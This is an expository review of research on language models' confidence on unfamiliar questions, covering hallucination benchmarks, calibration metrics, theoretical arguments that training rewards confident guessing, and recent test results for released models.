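# Language model confidence on unfamiliar questions and newly taught facts

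## What counts as an unfamiliar question, and how a model's confidence is measured

A large language model is a computer program that generates text piece by piece, after training on a very large amount of writing. It can answer many factual questions from memory. When asked about something it didn't learn in training, it often gives a specific answer in the same confident tone. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn. When asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a plausible title, with a university and a year, but none gave the correct title or year.

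The wording of these answers doesn't show that they are guesses, so researchers have looked for other signals that might, and for ways to train models to express uncertainty. Both lines of work depend on how a model learns facts.

### Where a model's facts come from

Most of the facts a model knows come from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Developers run a very large amount of text through the model and adjust its parameters (its internal numbers) so that it predicts each next piece of text a little better. The parameters tend to encode facts that recur in the text, but mostly not facts that appear once or never.

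Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example pairs a prompt with a target response, and the model learns to imitate the target. People or models write the targets without information about which facts the model being trained has already learned, so some targets will contain facts that are new to it.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own responses rather than on target responses. A reward function scores each response, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Whoever designs the reward function decides whether "I don't know" scores above or below a wrong guess.

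To study what a model has in memory, experimenters mostly use closed-book question answering, in which the model answers a short factual question ("Where is Paris located?") without documents or web search. A product that can search may well look up the answer, and a looked-up answer is little evidence of what the model has in memory.

### Kinds of unfamiliar question

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, call a question unfamiliar when it resembles the questions in the fine-tuning data but requires knowledge the pretrained model lacks. The birthday question is an example, because its format is ordinary and only the fact is missing. Unfamiliarity depends on the model and comes in degrees. To measure it for trivia questions, Kang and colleagues sample twelve answers from the pretrained model and count the wrong ones.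 Other researchers use a similar sampling test to sort facts into Known and Unknown.

Benchmark builders find unfamiliar questions in several ways. Some collect real facts that are recorded so rarely that the model probably missed them. Others ask about events after the training cutoff, the date at which a model's training text ends, though the model may have learned an answer that used to be true. Builders can also invent a person, an institute or a scientific concept, so that every specific answer about it is false. Or they can use questions nobody can answer, because the questions call for speculation, have no settled answer, or leave out essential information.

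The borders between these are not sharp. One question in the "unknowable" category of *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks for the colour of a kiosk on a particular Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026. Anyone who walked past that day could answer it, but a model can't, because probably nobody wrote the answer down.

Benchmark builders also have to guess which facts are obscure to a model. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) assembled 3,000 questions for *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, split equally among invented entities, post-cutoff events, obscure facts, and values blacked out of a document supplied with the question. Pooled over fourteen models, 23.6% of the responses on obscure facts were correct and unqualified, against 4.8% on post-cutoff events. This suggests that a fair number of the "obscure" questions were familiar to at least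 one of the models.

Results on one kind of question may not hold for another. For example, no specific answer about an invented entity can be right, so the ideal confidence in any such answer is zero, and a model that doubted everything would look perfect on these questions. To test whether a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, researchers need questions that it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

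Şenol and colleagues tested whether models that do well on one kind of unfamiliar question also do well on the others. Their score combines how often a model declines to answer, how often it avoids stating a falsehood without qualification, and how well its stated confidence fits the answers it gives. Across the fourteen models, scores on invented entities, post-cutoff events and obscure facts had correlations between 0.82 and 0.95. Scores on the blacked-out documents showed no detectable relation to any of these, though the uncertainty is wide with so few models. Nova Pro, for example, ranked tenth on invented entities and first on the documents.

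The high correlations are weaker evidence of a shared skill than they seem, because the score depends mostly on declining to answer, and a model that declined nearly everything would do well on all three kinds of question. The researchers ruled this out for the documents by restoring the missing values and asking again, which got correct answers 99.2% of the time. They ran no matching control for the other two kinds.

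Models can be much better at recognising questions nobody can answer than questions that only they cannot answer. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let models abstain by declaring a question either defective or beyond their own ability. It scored each type of declaration with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On knowledge questions, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 69.8 at spotting defective questions and 4.0 at recognising its own failures, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 and 29.0. A benchmark made up only of unanswerable questions would have overstated how well both models recognise when they cannot answer.

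Invented facts are also a problem in fine-tuning experiments. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, considered teaching a model made-up facts and decided against it. Facts about a wholly invented subject are unrepresentative, because most facts that are new to a model concern a subject already in its training data. A false fact about a real subject, such as that Barack Obama was born in London, may overwrite existing knowledge instead of adding new knowledge.

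### Two errors that share a name

Researchers call the invented birthday a "hallucination". They also use the word for a different error, which causes a lot of confusion.

A fabrication is a specific false answer to a question whose answer the model never learned. A lost fact is a wrong answer, after fine-tuning, to a question that the model answered correctly before. Gekhman and colleagues study lost facts, as do Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, though this is not clear from either paper's title. Kaplan and colleagues explicitly distinguish lost facts from errors due to gaps in pretraining.

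Two questions from the data of Gekhman and colleagues show the difference between losing a fact and fabricating an answer. Before fine-tuning, Google's PaLM 2-S consistently named Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind. When asked where Benedict is, it never answered Hubbard County, and instead gave Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. If a fine-tuned version gets both questions wrong, it has lost the fact about Science of Mind but is fabricating about Benedict, as it did before fine-tuning.

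The remedy depends on whether the model ever learned the answer. A model that never learned where Benedict is should say it doesn't know. But if it could name Holmes before fine-tuning, it should still name him afterward, and answering "I don't know" would also be a failure.

The measurements also differ. Gekhman and colleagues track accuracy on test questions that share no subjects or answers with the fine-tuning data. The model should still be unable to answer questions it could not answer before, so a fall in accuracy mostly reflects errors on facts it used to get right. This measure does not detect fabrication, because a model that used to decline a question and now answers it with an invented city loses no accuracy.

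Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, make a related distinction, between wrong answers from a model that lacks the knowledge and wrong answers from a model that has it. Errors despite knowledge overlap only partly with lost facts, because they can occur without fine-tuning and because a lost fact may be gone from the parameters or still present in them. Gekhman and colleagues count both cases as hallucination and do not determine which one they are observing.

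### Ways to read a model's confidence

Token probability is the signal closest to the machinery. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, or token. Multiplying these along an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$ gives the probability of the whole answer:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The product shrinks as an answer gets longer, so researchers often take the $T$-th root. A harder problem is that the formula measures only one wording of an answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, point out that a model divides its probability among "Washington", "George Washington, the first US president" and every other wording of the same answer. They avoided this by using multiple-choice questions with lettered options, where one token stands for each answer.

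Measuring agreement among repeated samples avoids the wording problem, as long as answers with the same meaning count as the same answer. If a model gives three different birthdays for the same person in three attempts, that is a strong sign of guessing. Consistent answers are weaker evidence that the model knows the answer, because it can repeat a mistake. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three every time, although there is only one.

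Stated confidence is the easiest signal to get from a commercial model, because it only requires asking for a number. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked for an option from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100, where 25 meant a blind guess, and they scored a refusal as a random answer at 25%. It is not always clear what the number refers to. Şenol and colleagues asked for confidence in a separate turn and told models to report zero if they had given no answer. Depending on the model, they did so for between 6.9% and 79.6% of abstentions. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 5 Sonnet mostly reported figures such as 0.95 or 0.98 after declining, which plausibly express confidence in the decision to decline.

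P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being correct. Kadavath and colleagues show the model an answer, often one of its own, ask whether it is true or false, and measure the probability the model assigns to "True". They also train a predictor to estimate, before any answer is proposed, whether the model will get the question right. They call this estimate P(IK), for "probability that I know".

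The last signal is behaviour, the one ordinary users see when the model hedges or declines to answer. Behaviour is hard to score at scale. In a validation sample from Şenol and colleagues, two human coders agreed closely on whether a response was an abstention, a hedge, or an outright answer that was right or wrong (0.91 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Agreement between the human coders and the automatic rules used for the published scores was only 0.41, or 0.67 when hedging and abstaining counted as one category.

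Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that these signals are not interchangeable, because a model's token probabilities can fit its accuracy while its stated confidence does not, or the other way round. Fine-tuning can shift one signal without the others. Declining to answer also depends on a threshold for how much doubt is too much. Among the models Şenol and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4-mini declined only 28% of questions, the second-lowest rate, yet its stated confidence had the second-best fit to the accuracy of the answers it gave. Gemma 4 31B declined 57% and had the worst fit.

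### Scoring confidence: a worked example

Whatever signal is used to measure confidence, the usual scores need a confidence between 0 and 1 for each answer and a label of right or wrong. Suppose a model answers 500 familiar questions and 500 unfamiliar ones. It gets 400 of the familiar questions right and 100 of the unfamiliar ones right by lucky guessing, so its overall accuracy is 50%. The comparison below keeps these answers fixed and varies only the confidence attached to them.

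Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers given 70% confidence, 70% should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the $n$ answers into bins $B_b$ by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_b) - \text{acc}(B_b)\bigr|$$

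AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

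| Confidence the model gives | ECE, all questions | ECE, unfamiliar half | AUROC, all questions | Brier, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% always | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 50% always | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% if familiar, 70% if not | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 80% if familiar, 20% if not | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

If the model always states 90% confidence, each right answer contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier score and each wrong one contributes 0.9² = 0.81. Half the answers are right, so the average is 0.41. If the model always states 50%, every answer contributes 0.25. If it states 80% for some answers and 20% for others, its confidence is close to the outcome for four answers in five, which contribute 0.04 each. The fifth contributes 0.64, so the average is 0.16.

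The model that always gives 50% is 30 points too low on the familiar half and 30 too high on the unfamiliar half. These errors cancel, so it is perfectly calibrated on the mixture, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that always predicting the overall accuracy drives ECE towards zero. The Brier score is harder to manipulate, because a model minimises its expected score only by reporting the true probability. However, Brier scores from different question sets are not comparable. A model that guesses randomly on four-option questions and always reports 25% scores 0.1875, while one that always reports 0% on questions about invented entities scores 0, the best possible result.

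The 90%-and-70% model ranks its answers as well as the 80%-and-20% model, since AUROC depends only on order. But it is 50 percentage points overconfident on unfamiliar questions, and its Brier score is worse than that of the model that always gives 50%. Some authors would still call it well calibrated, because they use "calibration" for the ranking of outcomes, as *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) does. It therefore helps to check how a paper uses the term.

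AUROC can also be misleading when it is computed over a mix of familiar and unfamiliar questions. The 0.80 in the table comes entirely from the difference in confidence between the two groups. Every answer in the unfamiliar half has the same confidence, so confidence does not distinguish correct guesses from incorrect ones there, and the AUROC for that half is 0.50.

These failures are easy to see when a test has equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar questions, but harder to see when few are unfamiliar. Consider a test with 950 familiar questions and 50 unfamiliar ones, on which the model again gets 80% of the familiar questions and 20% of the unfamiliar ones right. Its overall accuracy is 77%, so if it gives 80% confidence every time, its calibration error is 0.03. Most readers would consider that excellent, but the model is overconfident by 60 points on the unfamiliar questions.

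## Theoretical arguments that training rewards confident guessing

A test with few unfamiliar questions can miss a model's overconfidence on them. Theorists have traced this overconfidence to three parts of ordinary training: imitating target responses in fine-tuning, predicting text in pretraining, and scoring answers as right or wrong.

### Imitating an author who knows more

The AI researcher Leo Gao set out the imitation argument in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021). Behavior cloning means training a model to reproduce expert demonstrations, as in supervised fine-tuning. The person who writes a demonstration knows some things the model doesn't, so the model learns to copy that person's confident answers without the knowledge that justified them.

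A small calculation makes this concrete. Suppose the fine-tuning data contain many questions about birthdays the model never learned, and every target response gives the correct date. Training lowers the loss, which for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the target. The model can't work out the dates, so it can do no better than spread its probability evenly over all 365. If it reserves a probability $q$ for "I don't know", its loss is

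$$-\ln\frac{1-q}{365} = \ln 365 - \ln(1-q)$$

The loss is 5.90 when $q$ is 0 and 6.59 when $q$ is 0.5, so training pushes $q$ towards zero. If a share $s$ of the targets were "I don't know" instead, the loss would be lowest at $q = s$. The model would then say "I don't know" as often as it appeared in the targets, regardless of what the model knew.

Gao puts the point more generally. Suppose a demonstrator's response $x$ depends on some information $h$ that the model lacks. The best imitation available to the model is an average over the possibilities:

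$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling from this average is equivalent to guessing $h$ and then treating the guess as an observation. In the birthday case, the model guesses a date and states it as confidently as someone who had looked it up.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. If demonstrators write "I don't know" in response to questions the model could answer, the model learns to withhold what it knows. Gao considers this less dangerous than fabrication, although it could lead people to underestimate the model. Mismatches can involve skills as well as facts. For example, a model that is worse at mental arithmetic than its demonstrators will still use a calculator only as often as they did.

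John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk summarised by The Decoder that fine-tuning can teach a model to guess. If a model has already learned that *Star Wars* is science fiction, a fine-tuning example with that answer trains it to report what it has learned. If it has never come across the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, an example with the answer "Solo" trains it to answer without that information. Both answers are correct, so checking the data for errors wouldn't prevent the problem. Schulman expected the same problem when developers train a small model on ChatGPT's answers, because ChatGPT has information that the small model lacks.

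In a note on reinforcement learning, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) applies this argument only to questions that a model must answer from memory. When a prompt includes the document to summarise, the model has the same information as the person who wrote the example summary. When a user asks for a story, the response doesn't need to be factual.

For questions that do rely on memory, Goldberg says that a model trained on an answer it didn't know might memorise that one fact, which is harmless, or might learn to produce a plausible answer whenever it lacks a real one, including on new questions. The loss calculation shows which behaviour is optimal on the fine-tuning questions, but not how far that behaviour spreads to other questions, so Goldberg's claim that the argument "provably holds" is too strong. Finding out how far it spreads takes experiments, and Kang and colleagues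 tested one version of the idea as their "blind guess" hypothesis.

The people who write training targets usually can't tell which answers the model lacks, so they don't know where to make the target "I don't know." Schulman proposed using supervised examples to teach the model how to express doubt, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. He thought this feasible because models seem able to estimate whether they know the answer, at least to simple questions. Goldberg also thinks the supervised examples have to come first, since reinforcement learning can't reward "I don't know" if the model never produces it. He warns that the model may then say it too often.

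Gao and Goldberg both expect reinforcement learning to reduce fabrication because they think invented answers will score badly. Gao adds that a model may exploit flaws in the reward instead of becoming more accurate about its own knowledge. Schulman also saw a practical obstacle, because OpenAI's reward model at the time predicted which of two answers a person would prefer but not by how much, and people tend to approve of answers that sound right.

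### Facts that appear once in the training text

The imitation argument is about fine-tuning, but *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) derives a minimum rate of false statements for pretrained models. The result applies to arbitrary facts, which a model can't infer from any rule or pattern. One of the paper's examples is who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. To predict such text well, a model must give some probability to many sentences of this kind, but almost any it made up would be false.

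They make the setting easy for the model by assuming that all the training documents are true, that each contains at most one fact, and that there is no prompt to mislead the model. They also assume that false statements far outnumber true ones and that the training data don't indicate which unseen statements are true.

The proof relies on Alan Turing and I. J. Good's estimate of how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the statements in a large sample concern something the sample mentions only once, about 20% of further statements from the same source will concern something new. A model whose probabilities match the source must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements that weren't in the sample. It can't distinguish the few true ones from the many false ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

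Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that receive questions and can reply "I don't know". With probability at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{W} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here err is the rate of false answers and $N$ is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by $N$. $W$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers that any question has, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration.

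Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is then 0.20. Each question has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is 0.005, and the third is 0.015. A calibrated model, with $\delta = 0$, must give a false date at least 18% of the time. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to 0.118 and the minimum falls to 8%.

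The 20% is a share of statements, not people. If the other 80 million statements are about two million well-known people, then ten out of every eleven people in the data appear only once. The errors come from questions about people who never appear in the data, and the 20% is an estimate of how common those questions will be. A model can memorise a birthday that appears once, so it need not make errors about the people who appear only once. The theorem also assumes that questions mention people as often as the training text does, so someone who mostly asks about obscure people should expect more errors.

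Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound would be useless for birthdays. In place of the second term, it subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. There are 364 false dates for each true one, so it subtracts 0.82, which makes the minimum negative. The bound suits facts like the sandwich, which have vastly more false alternatives.

### How abstaining escapes the bound

Calibration in this theorem depends on the answers to which the model gives more than a threshold probability (1/364 for birthdays). $\delta$ compares their total probability under the model with their total probability in the training distribution, whereas calibration usually compares confidence with accuracy. The table shows what this definition means for a model that knows 80% of the birthdays it is asked for, if the training text never contains "I don't know".

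| Behaviour on the unknown 20% | $\delta$ | False answers, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates | 0 | 19.9% |
| Always gives one particular date | 0.20 | 19.9% |
| Says "I don't know" | 0.20 | 0% |

The bound doesn't imply any errors for a model that abstains on everything it doesn't know, because that model's $\delta$ of 0.20 cancels the singleton rate. Under the theorem, a calibrated model can say "I don't know" only about as often as the training text does. By the ordinary standard, though, the abstaining model is perfectly calibrated, since it is certain of every answer it gives and every answer is right. Miscalibration alone doesn't reduce errors, since the model that always gives one date has almost the same $\delta$ as the abstaining model but makes as many errors as the one that guesses evenly.

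Kalai and colleagues expect $\delta$ to be small after pretraining because, if a model gave its favoured answers too much probability overall, scaling them all down would lower its loss. Training therefore tends to remove the discrepancy. They also point to charts from OpenAI in which GPT-4's confidence matches its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. This support is indirect because the charts measure calibration on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and Vempala note is different from the kind of calibration in their proof.

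Kalai and colleagues argue that results like these don't mean language models will always hallucinate, as people often conclude. A program that answers from a fixed database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" never fabricates anything. A substantial singleton rate is plausible even for a training set drawn from much of the web. Kalai and Vempala argue that developers remove duplicates, and that in many kinds of data a constant share of items appears only once however large the dataset grows. However, the 20% is only an illustration, and the proof doesn't establish the rate for a real training set.

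The singleton argument does not explain some well-known fabrications, such as invented citations. Books and articles usually appear in many catalogues and reference lists, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical need for a model to invent citations. They suggest that a model may have too little capacity to store all the real ones. Kalai and colleagues attribute other mistakes, such as miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", to a poor model. They report that DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, counts letters reliably by spelling the word out. Kalai and Vempala also concede that real text might be easier than their idealised setting, for example if having several facts in a document makes a model less likely to err.

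### Scoring guesses above "I don't know"

Later training could teach models to abstain rather than fabricate, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a graded rubric, under which an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a passable answer containing a fabrication.

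Suppose a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0. A guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$. Guessing therefore never scores lower than abstaining, and it scores higher on average whenever $p > 0$.

To change this, Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer, where $t$ is the confidence the test demands. An abstention still scores 0. The expected score from answering is

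$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ shows that the expected score for answering is positive when $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 3 (the 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2). If a model has an 80% chance of being right, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain.

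A model might answer 500 familiar questions with 80% accuracy and 500 unfamiliar ones with 20% accuracy. If correct answers earn one point and errors and abstentions earn zero, the model scores 500 by answering everything and 400 by abstaining on the unfamiliar half. If each error instead loses 3 points, it scores −1,000 by answering everything and 100 by abstaining on the unfamiliar half.

Many exams have used penalties like this, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each question to state the threshold, because otherwise a cautious model and a bold one could each be best under some unstated penalty. They also want mainstream benchmarks to include the penalties, arguing that a few specialised hallucination tests won't change much if developers mostly compete on tests that punish abstention. Web search doesn't remove the incentive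 to guess on such tests, because a guess still scores at least as well as an abstention when the search finds nothing useful.

The argument is weakest in its step from benchmarks to training. A benchmark score affects a model's parameters only if developers train on something similar or choose between versions by their scores. In OpenAI's summary of the paper, Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They repeated the case about incentives in *Nature* the following year (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*). Developers plausibly respond to leaderboards, but a survey of scoring rules can't show how much.

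The derivation also assumes that the model has a usable estimate of $p$. A model that is 90% confident on questions it gets right 20% of the time will keep answering under a penalty of 3 and lose points. Right-or-wrong scoring also rewards hedged guesses as much as confident ones if the grader looks only at the answer. A guess labelled "20% sure" then scores as well as one stated as fact.

The scoring argument also qualifies what Gao and Goldberg say about reinforcement learning. Invented answers score worse than correct ones, but this encourages a model to abstain only if abstaining scores better than being wrong. Goldberg's note suggests such a reward, with a very high score for correct answers, a fairly low one for abstentions and a strongly negative one for errors. If these scores are 1, 0.2 and −1, for example, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance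 of being right exceeds 60%.

### Predictions that experiments can test

If imitation is the main cause of fabrication, a model should fabricate more when a larger share of the Unknown examples in its fine-tuning data have specific answers, and less when "I don't know" replaces those answers. The same dataset should cause more fabrication in a model that knows less. Training a model to answer "I don't know" on Known examples should make it refuse questions it can answer.

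The singleton bound implies that models should already fabricate before fine-tuning, and that they should do so more for some kinds of facts than others. Researchers could test this by pretraining small models on synthetic facts, varying how many appear only once, and measuring whether the error rate changes with that number.

Researchers can test the scoring argument by varying the penalty for errors during reinforcement learning while keeping the model and the questions fixed. A model that estimates its own accuracy well should abstain below 50% confidence when the penalty is 1, and below 90% when it is 9. With no penalty, reinforcement learning should remove abstentions, even those taught by supervised fine-tuning. If reinforcement learning simply made models more honest about what they don't know, one would expect the opposite.

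All of these predictions are about models making up answers. A model could learn to guess where Benedict is and still correctly name Ernest Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind. If fine-tuning on new facts also makes models forget old ones, something else must cause the forgetting.

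## Tests of released models on questions they cannot answer

If training rewards guessing, released models should often make up an answer when they could decline. Most do, but some do it far more than others, and a model may guess on one kind of question and decline on another.

### How often current models guess

The newest results come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The company asks models factual questions about business, law, health, science, software engineering and the humanities, and lets them decline to answer. The net score runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise it, wrong answers lower it and refusals leave it unchanged, so a model with equal numbers of right and wrong answers gets 0. The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partial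 answers and refusals.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its scale suggests, these figures are enough to work out roughly how Carbon and Fable 5.1 responded:

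| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong, as a share of all responses that weren't right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Fable 5.1 gets more questions right than Carbon. But when it doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one about two times in three, compared with one in nine for Carbon. Which model is preferable depends on how much errors matter. Without a penalty for errors, Fable 5.1 would score nine points higher, but with a penalty of 3 points per error, Carbon would score about 45 points and Fable 5.1 about 2.

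Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but its net score isn't among the top three, which means it got fewer than half of the questions right.

Scores have risen a lot in a year. The original version of *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The best model then, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only two others scored above zero. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it than on the original, so the rise isn't due to an easier test. Part of the improvement may come from greater knowledge, since a model that knows more scores higher even if it guesses just as readily.

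Very capable models can still guess a great deal. *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?*, a 2026 newsletter article by karozieminski, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86% on the original version, against 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. It also lists several coding and reasoning benchmarks on which GPT-5.5 led. The article is a secondary source, and its rates aren't comparable with those from the current version.

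### Where models decline and where they fabricate

A single score over many topics doesn't show what kind of unfamiliar question leads a model to guess. EHQ-3000, the test by Şenol and colleagues, separates invented entities, post-cutoff events, obscure facts and blacked-out documents. The researchers ran it on fourteen models in August 2026, with search and step-by-step reasoning switched off. Five of the models show how widely the results vary:

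| Model | Declined or hedged | Wrong and unqualified | Right and unqualified | Calibration error of unqualified answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86% | 11% | 3% | 0.42 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74% | 16% | 10% | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57% | 32% | 10% | 0.55 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57% | 39% | 4% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 63% | 9% | 0.37 |

GPT-5.4-mini gave many more false answers than Gemma 4 31B but reported lower confidence in them. Only 9% of Gemma's unqualified answers were right. If Gemma was overconfident at every confidence level, its calibration error of 0.74 means that its average confidence was about 83%. GPT-5.4-mini got 12% of its unqualified answers right, and its average confidence can't have been above 49%. A user who asked both models how confident they were would therefore get some warning from GPT-5.4-mini and very little from Gemma.

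The percentages in the table probably exaggerate how much the models fabricate. On the 560 responses that human coders also labelled, the automatic rules understated declining and hedging by 14 percentage points and overstated unqualified falsehoods by 15. They understated declining and hedging by about 12 points less for Claude models than for other models. This explains some of Claude's lead but not all of it, because the same four Claude models still ranked highest under the human labels.

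Models did best on the blacked-out documents. In a check on 259 of them, models declined or hedged 96.6% of the time when the value was missing. GPT-5.4-mini answered all 259 questions correctly once the researchers restored the values, so trouble stating a fact in front of it doesn't explain its many false answers elsewhere.

Invented entities divided the models most sharply. Because no specific answer can be right, the researchers' combined score reduces to

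$$0.75 \times \text{share declined or hedged} + 0.25 \times (1 - \text{average confidence in the false answers})$$

Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.932, so it must have declined or hedged at least 91% of the time. The lowest-scoring model, at 0.106, declined or hedged at most 14% of the time and gave its made-up answers an average confidence of at least 57%.

Questions about obscure facts were the hardest kind, with an average score of 0.395. Since 23.6% of the responses were right and unqualified, at least 38% must have been wrong and unqualified to bring the average that low. A plausible explanation is that these questions usually concern real subjects that the model has some information about, so they resemble questions it can answer. The name of an invented institute, by contrast, is new to the model.

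Results from *ConfidenceBench* fit this explanation. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested fifteen models on 200 multiple-choice questions they had written, 50 in each of four categories. The unknowable questions, such as the one about the colour of a Madrid kiosk, ask for details that no model could have learned. Word-lookup questions ask for a particular word in a famous text, such as the fifth word of chapter seven of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*. A model has learned a lot about Harry Potter but may not be able to recall that word.

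On the unknowable questions, models tended to report 25% confidence, the chance that a blind guess is right. They were right more often than that, perhaps because some colours are more likely than others for a kiosk. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the most overconfident model in the study, was slightly underconfident on these questions. It was severely overconfident on word lookup and on spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over.

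Models that know more aren't reliably better at recognising what they don't know. Ren and colleagues gave eighteen models questions that normally require a web search, without letting them search. Gemini 3 Flash answered the most questions correctly (32.3%) but scored 29.0 for recognising its own failures. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o scored 67.4 and 66.6 on that measure, although they answered only 8.3% and 10.4% of the questions correctly.

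### How well stated confidence fits accuracy

*ConfidenceBench* also gives the most direct recent comparison of stated confidence. Its other category is mathematics, where a small slip leads to a plausible wrong option. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran each model three times and used the Brier score, for which lower is better. The last column of the table below gives the score each participant would get by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence.

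| Participant | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

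The best models matched the volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. These models' confidence was clearly informative, since they scored far better than they would have by always giving the same number. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored as well by saying 69% every time, and Flash-Lite would have scored much better by always saying 55%. Flash-Lite mostly reported either about 25% or above 80%.

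ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that five of the fifteen models scored worse than the 0.1875 expected from random guessing at 25% confidence. This sounds more damning than it is. A random guesser's results are easier to predict, because it is wrong three times in four, while a model that is right two times in three has to work out which third of its answers are wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five, but its confidence still carried some information about which answers were right.

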